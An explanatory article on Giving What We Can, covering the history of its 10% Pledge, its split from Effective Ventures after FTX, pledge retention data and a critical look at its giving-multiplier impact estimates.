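# Giving What We Can: the 10% Pledge, effective giving and the funding of work on AI risk

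## What Giving What We Can is and how it developed

Giving What We Can is a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to the organisations that can do the most good with it. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young launched it in Oxford in November 2009. The pledge is public but not legally binding. The organisation also runs a donation platform, reviews the bodies that recommend charities, and manages pooled funds, one of which has made grants for work on risks from advanced AI. It promotes what it calls effective giving, which means using evidence and reasoning to choose the donations that do the most good per dollar. Giving What We Can (2026) counts about 20,000 pledgers and other donors, who have together given more than $500 million.

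Effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, grew partly out of Giving What We Can. The two share founders and early staff, and they had the same legal parent organisation until 2024.

### Singer's argument

The reasoning behind the pledge goes back to the Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) asked what people in rich countries owed them.

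Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, which he expects few readers to dispute. He adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with the child's life. Singer also offers a weaker version of the principle, which requires us to prevent something very bad only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks this version is enough for his case.

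The principle applies regardless of distance, so a stranger in Bengal has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child, provided that relief workers can get the help there. It also applies regardless of how many other people could act. A donor might reason that nobody owes more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in similar circumstances gave that much. Singer replies that most people will not give £5, so a donor who gives more will prevent more suffering.

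He concludes that what his society called charity is a duty. In his view, people who buy new clothes to look well dressed, when their old ones would keep them warm, ought to give the money away instead, and it is wrong not to.

Singer knew that many readers would think this asked too much. The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson had argued that a basic moral code must stay within reach of ordinary people, or compliance will break down. Singer treats where best to draw the line as a hard empirical question, but he thinks they underrate how much standards shape behaviour. A proposal to give away half of one's income will sound absurd where people regard a wealthy man who gives 5% as very generous, but it might sound narrow-minded in a society with other expectations. Giving What We Can later set out to change those expectations.

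### From a personal plan to a society

When Ord was an undergraduate in Melbourne, friends taunted him by asking why, if he believed what he said about ethics, he did not give most of his money to people starving in Africa. He came to find the suggestion sensible, as he recalls in Giving What We Can's *Toby Ord*. Around 2005 he wrote a paper on whether he ought to forgo a luxury whenever doing so could save a life, and concluded that he should, according to a 2011 profile in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

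Applying that rule to each purchase did not work. In an interview for the BBC's *Toby Ord*, Ord described agonising in the supermarket over a more expensive cereal and called this "a road to a nervous breakdown". He instead set himself a yearly allowance and gave everything above it to charity. On a salary of £33,000, he capped his spending at £20,000, then lowered the cap to £18,000 after a year. His wife, Young, set hers at £25,000. Ord expected to earn about £1.5 million before retirement, which would leave about £1 million to give.

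How much good the £1 million could do depended on where it went. Ord set out the sums in launch week in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell (*Dr. Toby Ord*, 2009). NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the British health service, would fund medicines at up to £30,000 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a unit that counts years lost to early death and years lived in poor health. In other countries, Ord found interventions that achieved as much for £3,000, others for £300, and so on down to about £3. His best figure was £2, at which price £1 million buys 500,000 years of healthy life. The good a donor does is the amount given multiplied by the good done per pound, so a person who raised both could, on these figures, achieve more than a thousand times as much.

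MacAskill had been looking for someone who lived by Singer's conclusion. He writes in *Getting inspired by cost effective giving* that almost all his philosophical colleagues accepted it but none acted on it. In May 2009 he met Ord for a coffee that lasted five hours. Strangers had also been writing to Ord to ask how they could join him, although no organisation existed yet. That November, Ord, MacAskill and Young launched the society at Balliol College with 23 members. Singer and the political philosopher Thomas Pogge took the pledge at the start. Giving What We Can also lists the development economists Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer, who later became a Nobel laureate, among its prominent early members.

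The society asked members to give much less than Singer's principle requires, and less than Ord asked of himself. *Giving What We Can*, a case study the University of Oxford prepared for a national assessment of research, explains the philosophical grounds. Ord is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges conduct by its results, and he had come to think that it is more important to judge long-term commitments than single acts. Someone who never donates does nothing obviously wrong on any particular day. A standing commitment also spares donors from reconsidering whether to give each time they buy something. Ord chose a tenth because it echoes the religious tithe and because people are more likely to keep a standard they can reach. Once they have given that much, they can spend the rest without guilt. He told the BBC that as a student on £14,000 he was among the richest 4% of people in the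 world, and that after giving away a tenth he would still be in the top 5%.

Press coverage brought recruits and some mockery. One Daily Mail reader called Ord and Young "a pair of freaks", and others said that generous people should keep quiet about their giving. Ord answered that publicity encourages other people to give, which is also why the pledge is public.

### Charity research, 80,000 Hours and the umbrella charity

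In its early years the society both recruited donors and evaluated charities. Ord's first choices were Stop TB, the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats a parasitic disease. Volunteers and later staff compared interventions using published estimates of cost per DALY. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based society reaches $250m in charity pledges*, the society recommended four charities by the time pledges had reached $250 million: the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, Deworm the World and Project Healthy Children.

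The society later gave this work up and relied on GiveWell, an evaluator that two former finance workers, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had set up in 2007 to research charities full time. It most likely stopped because the two groups were duplicating work. GiveWell had more researchers and, from 2011, a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Two of the society's four favourite charities were also among GiveWell's favourites for 2013. Published estimates also proved unreliable as a basis for the work. The society's website had quoted a cost of $3.41 per year of healthy life in India, a figure that matches a well-known estimate for deworming. In 2011 GiveWell found that this estimate was the result of spreadsheet errors and that the corrected cost was nearly a hundred times higher. Giving What We Can now says that it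 will not do its own charity evaluations.

Meanwhile some members had begun to ask what they could do with their careers as well as their money. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd soft-launched a project on this question in February 2011, first called High Impact Careers and then 80,000 Hours, after the rough length of a working life. Both the project and Giving What We Can wanted to hire staff, which required a legal entity. MacAskill, then managing director of Giving What We Can, recounts in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* that the directors decided around August 2011 to incorporate under one umbrella. In December seventeen people voted on a name, and the Centre for Effective Altruism clearly beat a shortlist that included the Rational Altruist Community and the Big Visions Network. MacAskill and his colleagues meant the public never to hear of the new entity, but the phrase "effective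 altruism" caught on and became the movement's name.

Accounts differ on when the Centre began. Giving What We Can dates the Centre's formation to 2011, and an EA Forum entry says it was incorporated that year. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) records that the company was incorporated on 23 February 2012 and registered as a charity on 20 November 2012. The Centre was therefore agreed on and named in 2011 but did not legally exist until 2012. Giving What We Can took on its first full-time staff in the summer of 2012.

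Graduate students at Rutgers founded Giving What We Can's first American student chapter by early 2011, and by 2013 there were others at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton, Warwick and elsewhere. As members took up careers and new causes alongside donating, effective altruism groups replaced the chapters, and the Centre took over support for the groups. The Centre worked with more than 100 university organisers in the year to June 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements*. Giving What We Can now does no community building apart from the pledge.

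### Beyond global poverty

At first, members pledged their money only to fighting poverty in the developing world. This fitted poorly with the society's reasoning, because a donor who wants to do the most good per pound has no reason to exclude whole fields before comparing them. Ord partly conceded this in launch week, when he said he thought lobbying to abolish the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy would do tremendous good if it succeeded. He stayed with health because its results could be analysed, whereas donors in other fields might achieve little or even do harm.

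Over the next few years, the people around Ord became more persuaded of the case for other causes. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces the change to works such as Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis on the importance of the far future and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drew many readers to AI safety. The argument rested on scale, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Ord's own research shifted in the same direction, and in 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Giving What We Can opened its pledge to any cause. Its members now also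 fund animal welfare, climate work and AI safety, and its stated aim is a world "without preventable suffering or existential risk".

The strongest objection to the change is one that Ord had raised about farm policy. A donor to a lobbying campaign has to ask how likely it is that their donation will decide whether the campaign succeeds. Donors trying to prevent a rare catastrophe face the same difficulty. A malaria charity can count nets and estimate deaths averted, but nobody can count the disasters that a research grant prevented, so donors cannot make the comparisons in pounds per DALY on which the society first based its case. They must rely more on the judgement of whoever selects the grants. The wider pledge is also harder to explain to a newcomer than a society against poverty.

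### FTX and independence

The Centre for Effective Altruism took on more projects, eventually more than ten, and changed its name to Effective Ventures Foundation on 25 August 2022, as Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* records. One of the projects kept the old name. Less than three months after the change, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy amid allegations of fraud against its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison. FTX and its affiliates had been large donors to effective altruism, and Giving What We Can had received $700,000 from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking arm of the company's foundation.

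When FTX failed, the UK charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of its money. One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another, MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022.

In its report of May 2024, the Commission found that the trustees had ringfenced the FTX funds and acted quickly to protect the charity. Under a settlement, they returned about $4.2 million to the FTX estate. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the funds, but it did find weak governance. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts. Staff had no formal training on conflicts, and the charity had no dedicated finance team before 2022 even though its income had grown. Both trustees with FTX ties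 resigned during the inquiry.

In November 2023 the trustees decided to make every project independent and eventually to wind the charity down. Giving What We Can announced its own departure in December. It said that it had considered leaving for some time, and that it wanted governance that matched its mission, inner workings that were clearer to outsiders, control of its costs, and the ability to manage its own legal and reputational risks. The last reason is easy to understand, since the collapse of one donor, FTX, had drawn all the charity's projects into an inquiry. In any case, the trustees' decision meant that Giving What We Can could not stay in the long term. It completed the separation on 31 August 2024 and now operates through separate charities in the UK and the US (Giving What We Can, 2024).

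The leadership changed in the same weeks. Ord had led the society at its start, and MacAskill was managing it by 2011. Luke Freeman, an organiser from Sydney, became its head in 2020, while it was still a project of the Centre. In *Stepping down from GWWC* he explained that, with the separation complete, he could either commit to another three to five years or hand over. He left on 3 October 2024. Sjir Hoeijmakers, already interim chief executive, then got the permanent post after an open recruitment in which five candidates reached the final stage.

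### The plan to 2040

Giving What We Can wants to make significant and effective giving normal among people who can afford it. It aims to have 1 million pledgers giving a total of $3 billion a year by 2040, an average of $3,000 each, or a tenth of a $30,000 income. In 2025 the organisation grew from 10 to 16 core staff and dropped ten initiatives. It concentrates its events and media work on the US and UK, and has ruled out new offices elsewhere for 2026.

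Giving What We Can gained 1,080 new 10% pledges in 2025 and aims for about 1,500 in 2026, a rise of roughly 40%. If new pledges grew by 40% every year and nobody left, the total would reach about 590,000 by the end of 2040. Reaching a million by then would require new pledges to grow by about 46% a year. Growth of 40% would also miss the nearer goal of 20,000 pledgers by the end of 2028, bringing the total to about 16,600.

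The pledge has not yet spread far beyond the community where it began. Booths at effective altruism conferences and partnerships with organisations that have similar aims produced about 30% of new pledges in 2025. The organisation is now trying other conferences, well-known advocates such as the musician José González, and long-form video.

Giving What We Can leaves much of the surrounding work to others. GiveWell researches global health charities. The Life You Can Save, which grew from Peter Singer's work, recommends a vetted list of charities that fight poverty, and its *Peter Singer’s Drowning Child Experiment* sets out the thinking behind the organisation. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to commit part of what they make from selling their companies. Giving What We Can refers very wealthy donors elsewhere after a call or two. It also helps separate groups start in other countries.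 In 2024 it worked with the charity incubator Ambitious Impact to launch five, in New York, Italy, Belgium, India, and France with French-speaking Switzerland. Lucas (2024) explains in *August news* that this is because local organisations can fit their message to audiences that a single global one would miss.

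## Taking the pledge and keeping it

A person who takes the 10% Pledge signs a short statement, and their name goes on a public list. In the text Giving What We Can used in 2024, signers say they "can live well enough on a smaller income". They promise to give at least a tenth of their income, from a stated date until retirement, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others".

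The pledge was originally narrower than it is now. In 2011 it required members to give to organisations that would use the money "to fight poverty in developing countries". In the first half of 2014 Giving What We Can changed the purpose to helping people in developing countries "now and in the years to come", which allowed donations to health programmes that save lives without reducing poverty. Around the end of that year, after a long argument among members, it removed the reference to developing countries. Some feared that this change would dilute what the society stood for and hurt its credibility.

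Later edits to the wording were small. In 2020 Giving What We Can added blanks for the amount and end date, and in 2022 it added one for the start date, so that one text could serve all its pledges. On 1 July 2024 it announced that the Giving What We Can Pledge was now called the 10% Pledge, according to the EA Forum's *10% Pledge*.

### What counts towards the tenth

The pledge covers income over a working life, so a member does not have to give exactly a tenth every year. Someone with large medical bills or a house deposit to pay can skip a year and catch up later. Some American members save two or three years of donations and give them all at once, because they get tax relief only in years when they give a lot.

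Income normally means gross salary, wages or earnings from self-employment. Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* recommends using income before tax if the donations are tax-deductible, and accepts income after tax if they are not. British donors can also count Gift Aid, the tax relief that a charity reclaims on a donation. For example, a member who earns £40,000 before tax can meet a £4,000 pledge by giving £3,200, on which the charity reclaims £800.

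Pay other than salary is harder to classify. *What should income mean in pledging?* (2017), by a member whom Google paid partly in shares, quotes an older rule that excluded investment income and calls it a good start but still somewhat vague. The current advice for unusual cases is to use whatever the tax authorities count as income.

Members choose their own recipients, but must sincerely believe that these are the most effective they can find. Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* explains that a recipient need not be a registered charity. Members have supported lobbying groups and paid individuals to start a charity or carry out a research project. A gift made for personal reasons, such as one to a hospice that cared for a relative, does not count towards the pledge, but members can make such gifts in addition to it.

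Each member has an online dashboard that automatically records donations made through Giving What We Can's platform, and members can enter other donations by hand. Reporting is optional, and nobody checks whether members have given what they promised.

### Leaving, and the worry about permanence

A member resigns by filling in a form. Giving What We Can then ends the pledge and takes the member's name off the list, but any recurring donations continue until the member cancels them.

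Some people hesitate to make a promise that might last forty years. A pledger may later want to leave a safe job and live on savings for a while, or may come to hold different values. The pledge makes such changes harder, and some of its supporters see that as its purpose. The EA Forum's *Donation pledge* lists protection against "value drift", the gradual loss of one's altruistic aims, among the reasons to pledge.

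Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares the pledge to marriage, which people enter fully intending to stay but sometimes leave. It accepts two reasons for withdrawing. One is hardship, when a member cannot give the promised amount and still support themselves and their dependants reasonably well. The other is finding a way to do more good, such as founding a nonprofit that will take all of the member's money. It does not accept convenience as a reason. Giving What We Can suggests shorter Trial Pledges to people who think a pledge must never be broken.

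The reply mostly succeeds, but it also shows how little the pledge binds anyone. Only the member's conscience enforces it, so it will do most for people who take promises seriously, who also have the most to lose if they promise too early. The organisation used to make this harder to judge. Giving What We Can's *Our Mistakes* admits that some of the organisation's publicity presented the pledge as something to take quickly, and that the organisation had not always made clear whether members could leave. Giving What We Can has since rewritten that material, and it points people whose finances are still unsettled towards a temporary pledge.

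### The other pledges

Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* describes the Trial Pledge as an alternative, lasting between six months and five years at any percentage from 1% upwards. It suits people who want to see how regular giving affects their budget. They can renew it as often as they like, and some plan to do so throughout their careers. In early September 2026, 1,650 people had a Trial Pledge and 11,222 had the 10% Pledge.

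Students and unemployed people who take the 10% Pledge give 1% of their spending money, excluding money for tuition fees, and move to 10% once they have a job. This costs very little at first, but a student who signs is promising a tenth of a salary they don't yet have. A Trial Pledge at 1% costs the same and lets them decide about the 10% later.

The Further Pledge formalises what Toby Ord did with his salary. The donor sets a living allowance and gives away everything above it, including any pay rise, until retirement. Donors may find it easier to decide how much they need than what percentage to give. Only 22 people have taken this pledge.

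People can also pledge a share of their wealth, and Giving What We Can suggests 2.5%. This makes sense for someone with large assets and a small salary, such as a founder with company shares, because a tenth of their income would be far less than they could afford to give. There is also a Company Pledge of at least 10% of profits.

### One person's figures

A single person in the United States with $65,000 a year after tax is only just in the richest 1% of the world, according to the threshold Giving What We Can gave in September 2026. The threshold for the richest 2% was $47,000. The table shows what this person would owe in a year under each option, with assumed figures where an option depends on something other than after-tax income.

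| Option | Gives | Has left | Place after giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% Pledge, on income after tax | $6,500 | $58,500 | Top 2% |
| 10% Pledge, on a salary of $80,000 before tax | $8,000 | $57,000, plus any tax relief | Top 2% |
| Trial Pledge at 1% | $650 | $64,350 | Top 2%, just short of the top 1% |
| Student rate, if they return to study with $20,000 to spend | $200 | $19,800 | Below the top 2% |
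| Further Pledge with an allowance of $40,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | Below the top 2% |
| 2.5% of wealth, if they own $400,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | Top 2% |

For this person, 2.5% of wealth exceeds a tenth of after-tax income once they own more than $260,000. They would need an income of about $72,200 to stay in the top 1% after giving away a tenth.

Giving What We Can's online calculator, *How Rich Am I?*, shows readers where their income ranks globally. It first divides a household's after-tax income by the number of people who live on it, counting children the same as adults. To adjust for prices, it then converts the result into international dollars, each of which buys in any country what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. At 2025 prices, an international dollar costs $1.19 in the United States and about 24 rupees in India, so $65,000 becomes roughly 54,600 international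 dollars, and an Indian would need about 1.3 million rupees to live equally well. Finally, it compares this figure with the World Bank's projection of everyone's income in 2026. The user's percentile is the share of people who live on less.

Giving What We Can published the thresholds of $65,000 and $47,000 before it last checked the calculator's data in November 2026, so the calculator may now rank the same person slightly differently.

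Household size changes a person's income rank the most. A couple with two children who share $65,000 have $16,250 each, and would need $260,000 to rank as high as a single person with $65,000. The pledge page's claim that "anyone" who earns $65,000 after tax is in the top 1% is therefore wrong for many parents.

Several smaller problems make users look richer than they are. In many poor countries, the surveys behind the data measure spending, which tends to be lower than income. Surveys everywhere miss many of the very rich, so ranks within the top 1% may be a little too high. The calculator also compares incomes for 2026 using prices from 2025. Estimates from the World Inequality Database, which adds tax records and national accounts to surveys, often place people in rich countries lower. These estimates include more income at the very top, use income before tax and divide it among adults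 only.

A percentile is also a poor guide to what a person can afford. The calculator has no field for debts or savings, and it applies one price level to a whole country, so it doesn't distinguish a tenant in San Francisco from a homeowner in rural Ohio with the same income.

### Too much for some, too little for others

A flat rate is easy to remember but doesn't account for how much the giver has left. Someone who earns $20,000 and gives a tenth has $18,000 to live on and may go without things they need, while someone who earns $500,000 still has $450,000. The Life You Can Save recommends percentages that rise with income, whereas Giving What We Can asks for a tenth at every income.

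Giving What We Can says that people differ in how much they can give, and that each should find a level that suits them. *Clarifying the Giving What We Can pledge* argues that 10% "strikes a good balance" and is large enough to reflect the importance of the problems. People on low incomes can take a Trial Pledge at a lower rate, and those on high incomes can give more than 10%, which is a minimum.

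This works better for people on low incomes than for the rich. Low earners have a recognised alternative that lets them give less. High earners keep the pledge in full by giving exactly a tenth, and few make the larger commitment, the Further Pledge. There is about one Further Pledge for every 500 people on the 10% Pledge. Some people give more without a formal commitment. In an older survey, about a sixth of members said they had given over 10% in the previous year.

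### How many people have pledged

The organisation reached 5,000 pledgers in September 2020, almost eleven years after it started, and 10,000 in August 2025. About 600 people took the 10% Pledge in 2023, 900 in 2024 and 1,080 in 2025. By August 2026 there were 11,153 pledgers from 118 countries, about 1,150 more than a year earlier after resignations. Growth will probably have to speed up to meet the target of about 1,500 new pledges in 2026.

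Few well-known people outside philosophy and effective altruism have made the pledge a large part of their public image, though some writers have explained to their readers why they signed. The science writer Saloni Dattani did so in April 2025, after governments cut foreign aid. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog did the same in July. He was already giving around 20% of his earnings, and he offered a free subscription to readers who pledged and set up regular donations.

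### How many keep giving

Giving What We Can can see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers. The best public evidence about the rest comes from Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*. Aidan Whitfield, a researcher at the organisation, took people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023 and counted how many recorded any donation in each year after pledging. He then fitted a curve that falls quickly at first and levels off:

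share recording a donation = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

Here t is the number of years since the person pledged, starting from zero. The first term is a floor below which the share never falls. The second is the group that drops away, which shrinks by 48% a year. The formula gives these figures:

| Year of the pledge | Share recording a donation |
|---|---|
| First | 59% |
| Second | 44% |
| Third | 36% |
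| Fourth | 32% |
| Fifth | 30% |
| Sixth | 29% |
| Long run | 28% |

The curve fits the data closely, but the data cover only about ten years, and Whitfield warns that the floor could be lower or higher for recent pledgers. The measure can also be too low or too high. It misses members who give without recording it, but it counts a gift of any size. It also counts recurring donations that members may have stopped making, because the system kept recording donations entered on their dashboards until they cancelled the entries.

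About 65% of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donations for that year. The organisation ran a survey to find out whether people without records were giving anyway. Only about a tenth of the non-recorders surveyed replied, and 28 of those 48 said they had donated. If everyone without records had been as generous as those who replied, the organisation's records would have missed almost $25 million in donations for 2023, which Whitfield found implausible.

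He therefore followed up with 50 of the people who had not replied, by email and sometimes through LinkedIn. Six said how much they had given to highly effective charities in 2023, which in every case was nothing. Two more said they had donated but did not say how much. If the six are typical, only about 5% of those without records gave, and about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year.

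The answers of only six people are statistically compatible with up to 46% of the silent group having given, which would raise the share of all pledgers who gave to about two thirds. Whitfield thinks the true share is closer to the low figure, because people who had kept their promise would have been more willing to answer. That seems right, though the survey cannot show how many have abandoned the pledge. Most of those who answered the follow-up said they meant to give in future or had no income at the time, and the rules allow both.

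Whitfield (2026), in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, reports that people drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, so the percentages in the table are probably too high. Those who stay give more over time. People who took a Trial Pledge before the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average pledger. This may be partly because those who disliked giving left at the end of the trial, but it is still a good reason for an undecided person to start with a trial.

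### What the headline number counts

The public count leaves out people who have resigned. In August 2025 it stood at 9,999, although about 10,300 people had pledged in all. The other 300 or so had cancelled their pledges or had not yet started them. But people who stop giving without filling in the resignation form are still counted.

In a discussion of Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 results, Vasco Grilo, who has published his own analyses of the organisation's figures, objected that its website described everyone who had pledged as a "strong giving community". He thought this would lead readers to assume that nearly all pledgers were giving, whereas he had found that about 35% of them, including trial pledgers, had not reported any donations by February 2023. He proposed saying how many people "have pledged" instead.

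Whitfield replied that the website gave only the number of people who had taken pledges. He said that members had never had to record their donations, and that many of the most engaged did not record them. He also said the organisation had no reliable estimate of how many were fulfilling the pledge.

Grilo has the stronger argument. The count of pledges is accurate, but the organisation has continued to imply that the people counted are keeping their pledges. In September 2026 its pledge page still invited visitors to join the 11,222 individuals "who are living up to their values", which it cannot know because it sees the giving of fewer than a third of them. It has at least made the underlying problem a priority for 2026, with plans to improve how it introduces new members to the pledge, make donations easier to record, and contact pledgers who have not been recording them.

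## Judging how much a pledge adds

A signed pledge does not show how much extra money reaches charities. Some pledgers would have given anyway, some stop giving, and some choose charities that do little good. Giving What We Can tries to allow for all of this in its giving multiplier, the number of extra dollars it causes people to give to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends.

According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, the organisation produced $16 million of value for these charities in 2025 and cost its funders $2.3 million. That is about $7 of value for each dollar of cost, or a multiplier of 7x. Giving What We Can's *Our impact* says that a multiplier below 1x would mean rethinking the work, because funders could do more good by giving directly to the charities.

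The value comes from pledgers and from people who donate through the platform without pledging. Pledgers accounted for about three quarters of it in 2023–2024. Whitfield calculated the value from pledgers by averaging two estimates, one of the future giving of everyone who joined in those two years and one of the money all pledgers gave in that period. Adding the two would have counted some donations twice.

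He then subtracted what the staff might have given if they had worked elsewhere. He assumed that they would have earned twice as much and donated half of it, which comes to exactly the organisation's total costs and so takes 1 off the multiplier. The full sum for 2023–2024 is:

($20.4 million from pledgers + $7.0 million from other donors − $3.9 million for staff) ÷ $3.9 million of costs = 6.0

### From $100,000 to $15,000

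The average new pledger will give about $100,000 between signing and retiring, and Giving What We Can takes credit for about $15,000 of it. The steps below come from the 2023–2024 evaluation and are in 2024 dollars. The 2025 evaluation reached about the same figures, despite major changes to the model.

Pledgers who record their donations give an average of $8,491 a year. The model covers 35 years, from age 30 to 65, but so many people stop recording that the average pledger has only about ten years' worth of recorded giving, or $88,199. Surveys suggested that pledgers give 14% more than they record, which raises the total to $100,600. The model then makes three adjustments to this total.

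| Step | Size | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lifetime giving | | $100,600 |
| Discount for money that arrives later | 3.5% a year | $60,960 |
| Share that goes to highly effective charities | 77% | $47,192 |
| Share that pledgers would not have given anyway | 33% | $15,446 |

The discount is applied because a charity that receives money sooner can use it sooner or invest it. The rate comes from the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public spending.

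To estimate effectiveness, Whitfield's team classified the 100 organisations that received the most from pledgers and a random sample of 30 others. An organisation passed if Giving What We Can or another impact-focused evaluator recommended it, if it met the standards for the donation platform, or if it made an important contribution to effective giving itself. About 91% of the money given to the top 100 went to organisations that passed, compared with 52% of the money given to the 30 others. Whitfield assumed that unrecorded donations were half as likely as recorded ones to go to an organisation that would pass.

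The last adjustment accounts for what pledgers would have given without Giving What We Can, which they estimated in the surveys. Whitfield assumed that the organisation had half as much influence on people who did not reply, and arrived at 37% for most pledgers and 14% for a group of about 30 of the largest donors. The overall figure, weighted by the money each group gives, is 33%.

Someone deciding whether to sign should instead estimate how much the pledge would add to their own giving. Among the pledgers who replied, larger donors credited Giving What We Can with around 40% of their giving, and smaller donors with 55% to 70%. A person with $65,000 after tax would pledge $6,500 a year. Keeping the pledge would add $2,500 a year if they already give $4,000 to effective charities, or the full $6,500 if they would otherwise give nothing.

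Other organisations also recruit pledgers, so Giving What We Can advises crediting $10,000 to recruiting each one and the remaining $5,000 to keeping them giving over the years. The credit for a Trial Pledge rose from $2,000 to $5,000 in the 2025 evaluation, after the organisation found that trial pledgers reliably keep giving once they move to the 10% Pledge.

### Why the multiplier fell

Giving What We Can has published three evaluations of this kind. The spending per new pledge in the table is total spending, including the cost of the donation platform, divided by the number of new pledges.

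| | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving multiplier | 30x | 6x | 7x |
| Spending per year | $760,000 | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| New 10% Pledges per year | 1,200 | 700 | 1,080 |
| Spending per new pledge | $630 | $2,800 | $2,100 |
| Credit per 10% Pledge | $24,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Whitfield attributes the fall from 30x to 6x mostly to slower pledge growth and higher costs. New pledges per year fell by about 40%, and annual costs rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level, partly because of the separation from Effective Ventures. By a rough calculation, these two changes would reduce 30x to about 7x (30 × 0.6 ÷ 2.5), which supports his explanation.

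That check slightly exaggerates the effect of slower growth, because existing pledgers and other donors kept giving. If only the value from new pledges falls by 40%, the two changes bring the multiplier down to about 9x. The rest of the drop comes from changes in method. Whitfield assumed that average giving would fall in the years after people pledge, while the first evaluation assumed it would stay the same. He also excluded far more of the large donors who had not pledged.

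Higher costs caused most of the fall in the multiplier, which would have been about 17x for 2023–2024 if annual spending had stayed at its old level. In September 2026 Whitfield said that costs had been unusually low in 2020–2022 and that the organisation no longer aspires to 30x. He thinks a multiplier that high probably means the organisation is passing up worthwhile ways to grow.

The recovery in 2025 came from growth in pledges and donations. New 10% Pledges rose by 24%, new Trial Pledges by 43%, and the pledge donations that Giving What We Can caused to go to effective charities by 35%.

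### How far to trust the estimates

Giving What We Can has its own staff carry out the evaluations and uses the results to make its case to donors for funding, which is a good reason for caution. But it has also published its calculations and reported an 80% fall in its main measure of success.

Several of Whitfield's choices also lower the result. He surveyed the largest donors separately and found little sign that Giving What We Can had affected how much they gave. He therefore excluded four pledgers who averaged more than $1 million a year, and everyone without a pledge who gave $140,000 or more through the platform in a year. Excluding the second group removed about $20 million, or 45% of donations from people without a pledge. Giving What We Can has since heard from several pledgers giving at least $1 million who say that the organisation does affect how much they give.

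The credit per pledge depends heavily on a few assumptions. Changing one at a time in the 2023–2024 model gives roughly these results:

| Assumption | Credit per pledge |
|---|---|
| Best guess | $15,400 |
| Pledgers would have given 74% of the money anyway, not 67% | $12,300 |
| Only charities that Giving What We Can itself recommended count | $10,000 |
| Future money loses 10% of its value each year, not 3.5% | $8,100 |
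| All of Whitfield's pessimistic assumptions, including a 5% discount | $5,800 |

The discount rate matters most to donors who expect advanced AI to transform the world soon. Only about a fifth of a pledger's expected lifetime giving arrives in the first five years, so a donor who cares mainly about those years should value a pledge at much less than $15,000.

With every pessimistic assumption at once, the multiplier for 2023–2024 falls to 0.9x. Whitfield considers this very unlikely, because he would have to be wrong about everything in the same direction. The pessimistic case assumes that the staff could earn four times their salaries elsewhere and would give away half. Without any deduction for staff, the multiplier would be 2.9x even with the other pessimistic assumptions. Outsiders have told the organisation that even its best guess overestimates what the staff could earn.

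The weakest evidence concerns what pledgers would have given if they had never heard of Giving What We Can. Nobody can observe this, and people who like the organisation may give it too much credit. A comparison with similar people who never pledged would be better evidence, and Whitfield lists outside benchmarks among possible improvements. The estimate of recorded lifetime giving could also fall by 20% or more if Whitfield removed recurring donations that pledgers may have stopped making, although a larger correction for unrecorded giving should offset part of the drop.

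The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), an outside group that evaluates charitable causes, estimated that each extra dollar Giving What We Can spent in 2025 would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities. Its paper, *GWWC's giving multiplier*, calls Giving What We Can's own method generally reasonable and fairly conservative, but criticises the organisation's surveys because too few people answer them and the design may favour answers that agree with the question or appear in a certain position.

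That figure is probably too high. CEARCH found that each year's group of pledgers gave about the same amount every year, because rising incomes made up for people who dropped out, but Giving What We Can's later analysis found that average giving declines. However, Grilo (2025), an outside analyst, fitted different growth curves to the donations in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* and valued a pledge at $21,000 to $24,000, which is higher than the organisation's own figure.

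CEARCH estimated the return on the next dollar, which is what a potential funder needs to know, while Giving What We Can reports an average over all its spending. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* warned that the return on an extra dollar would be considerably lower than this average, since an organisation usually does its most productive work first.

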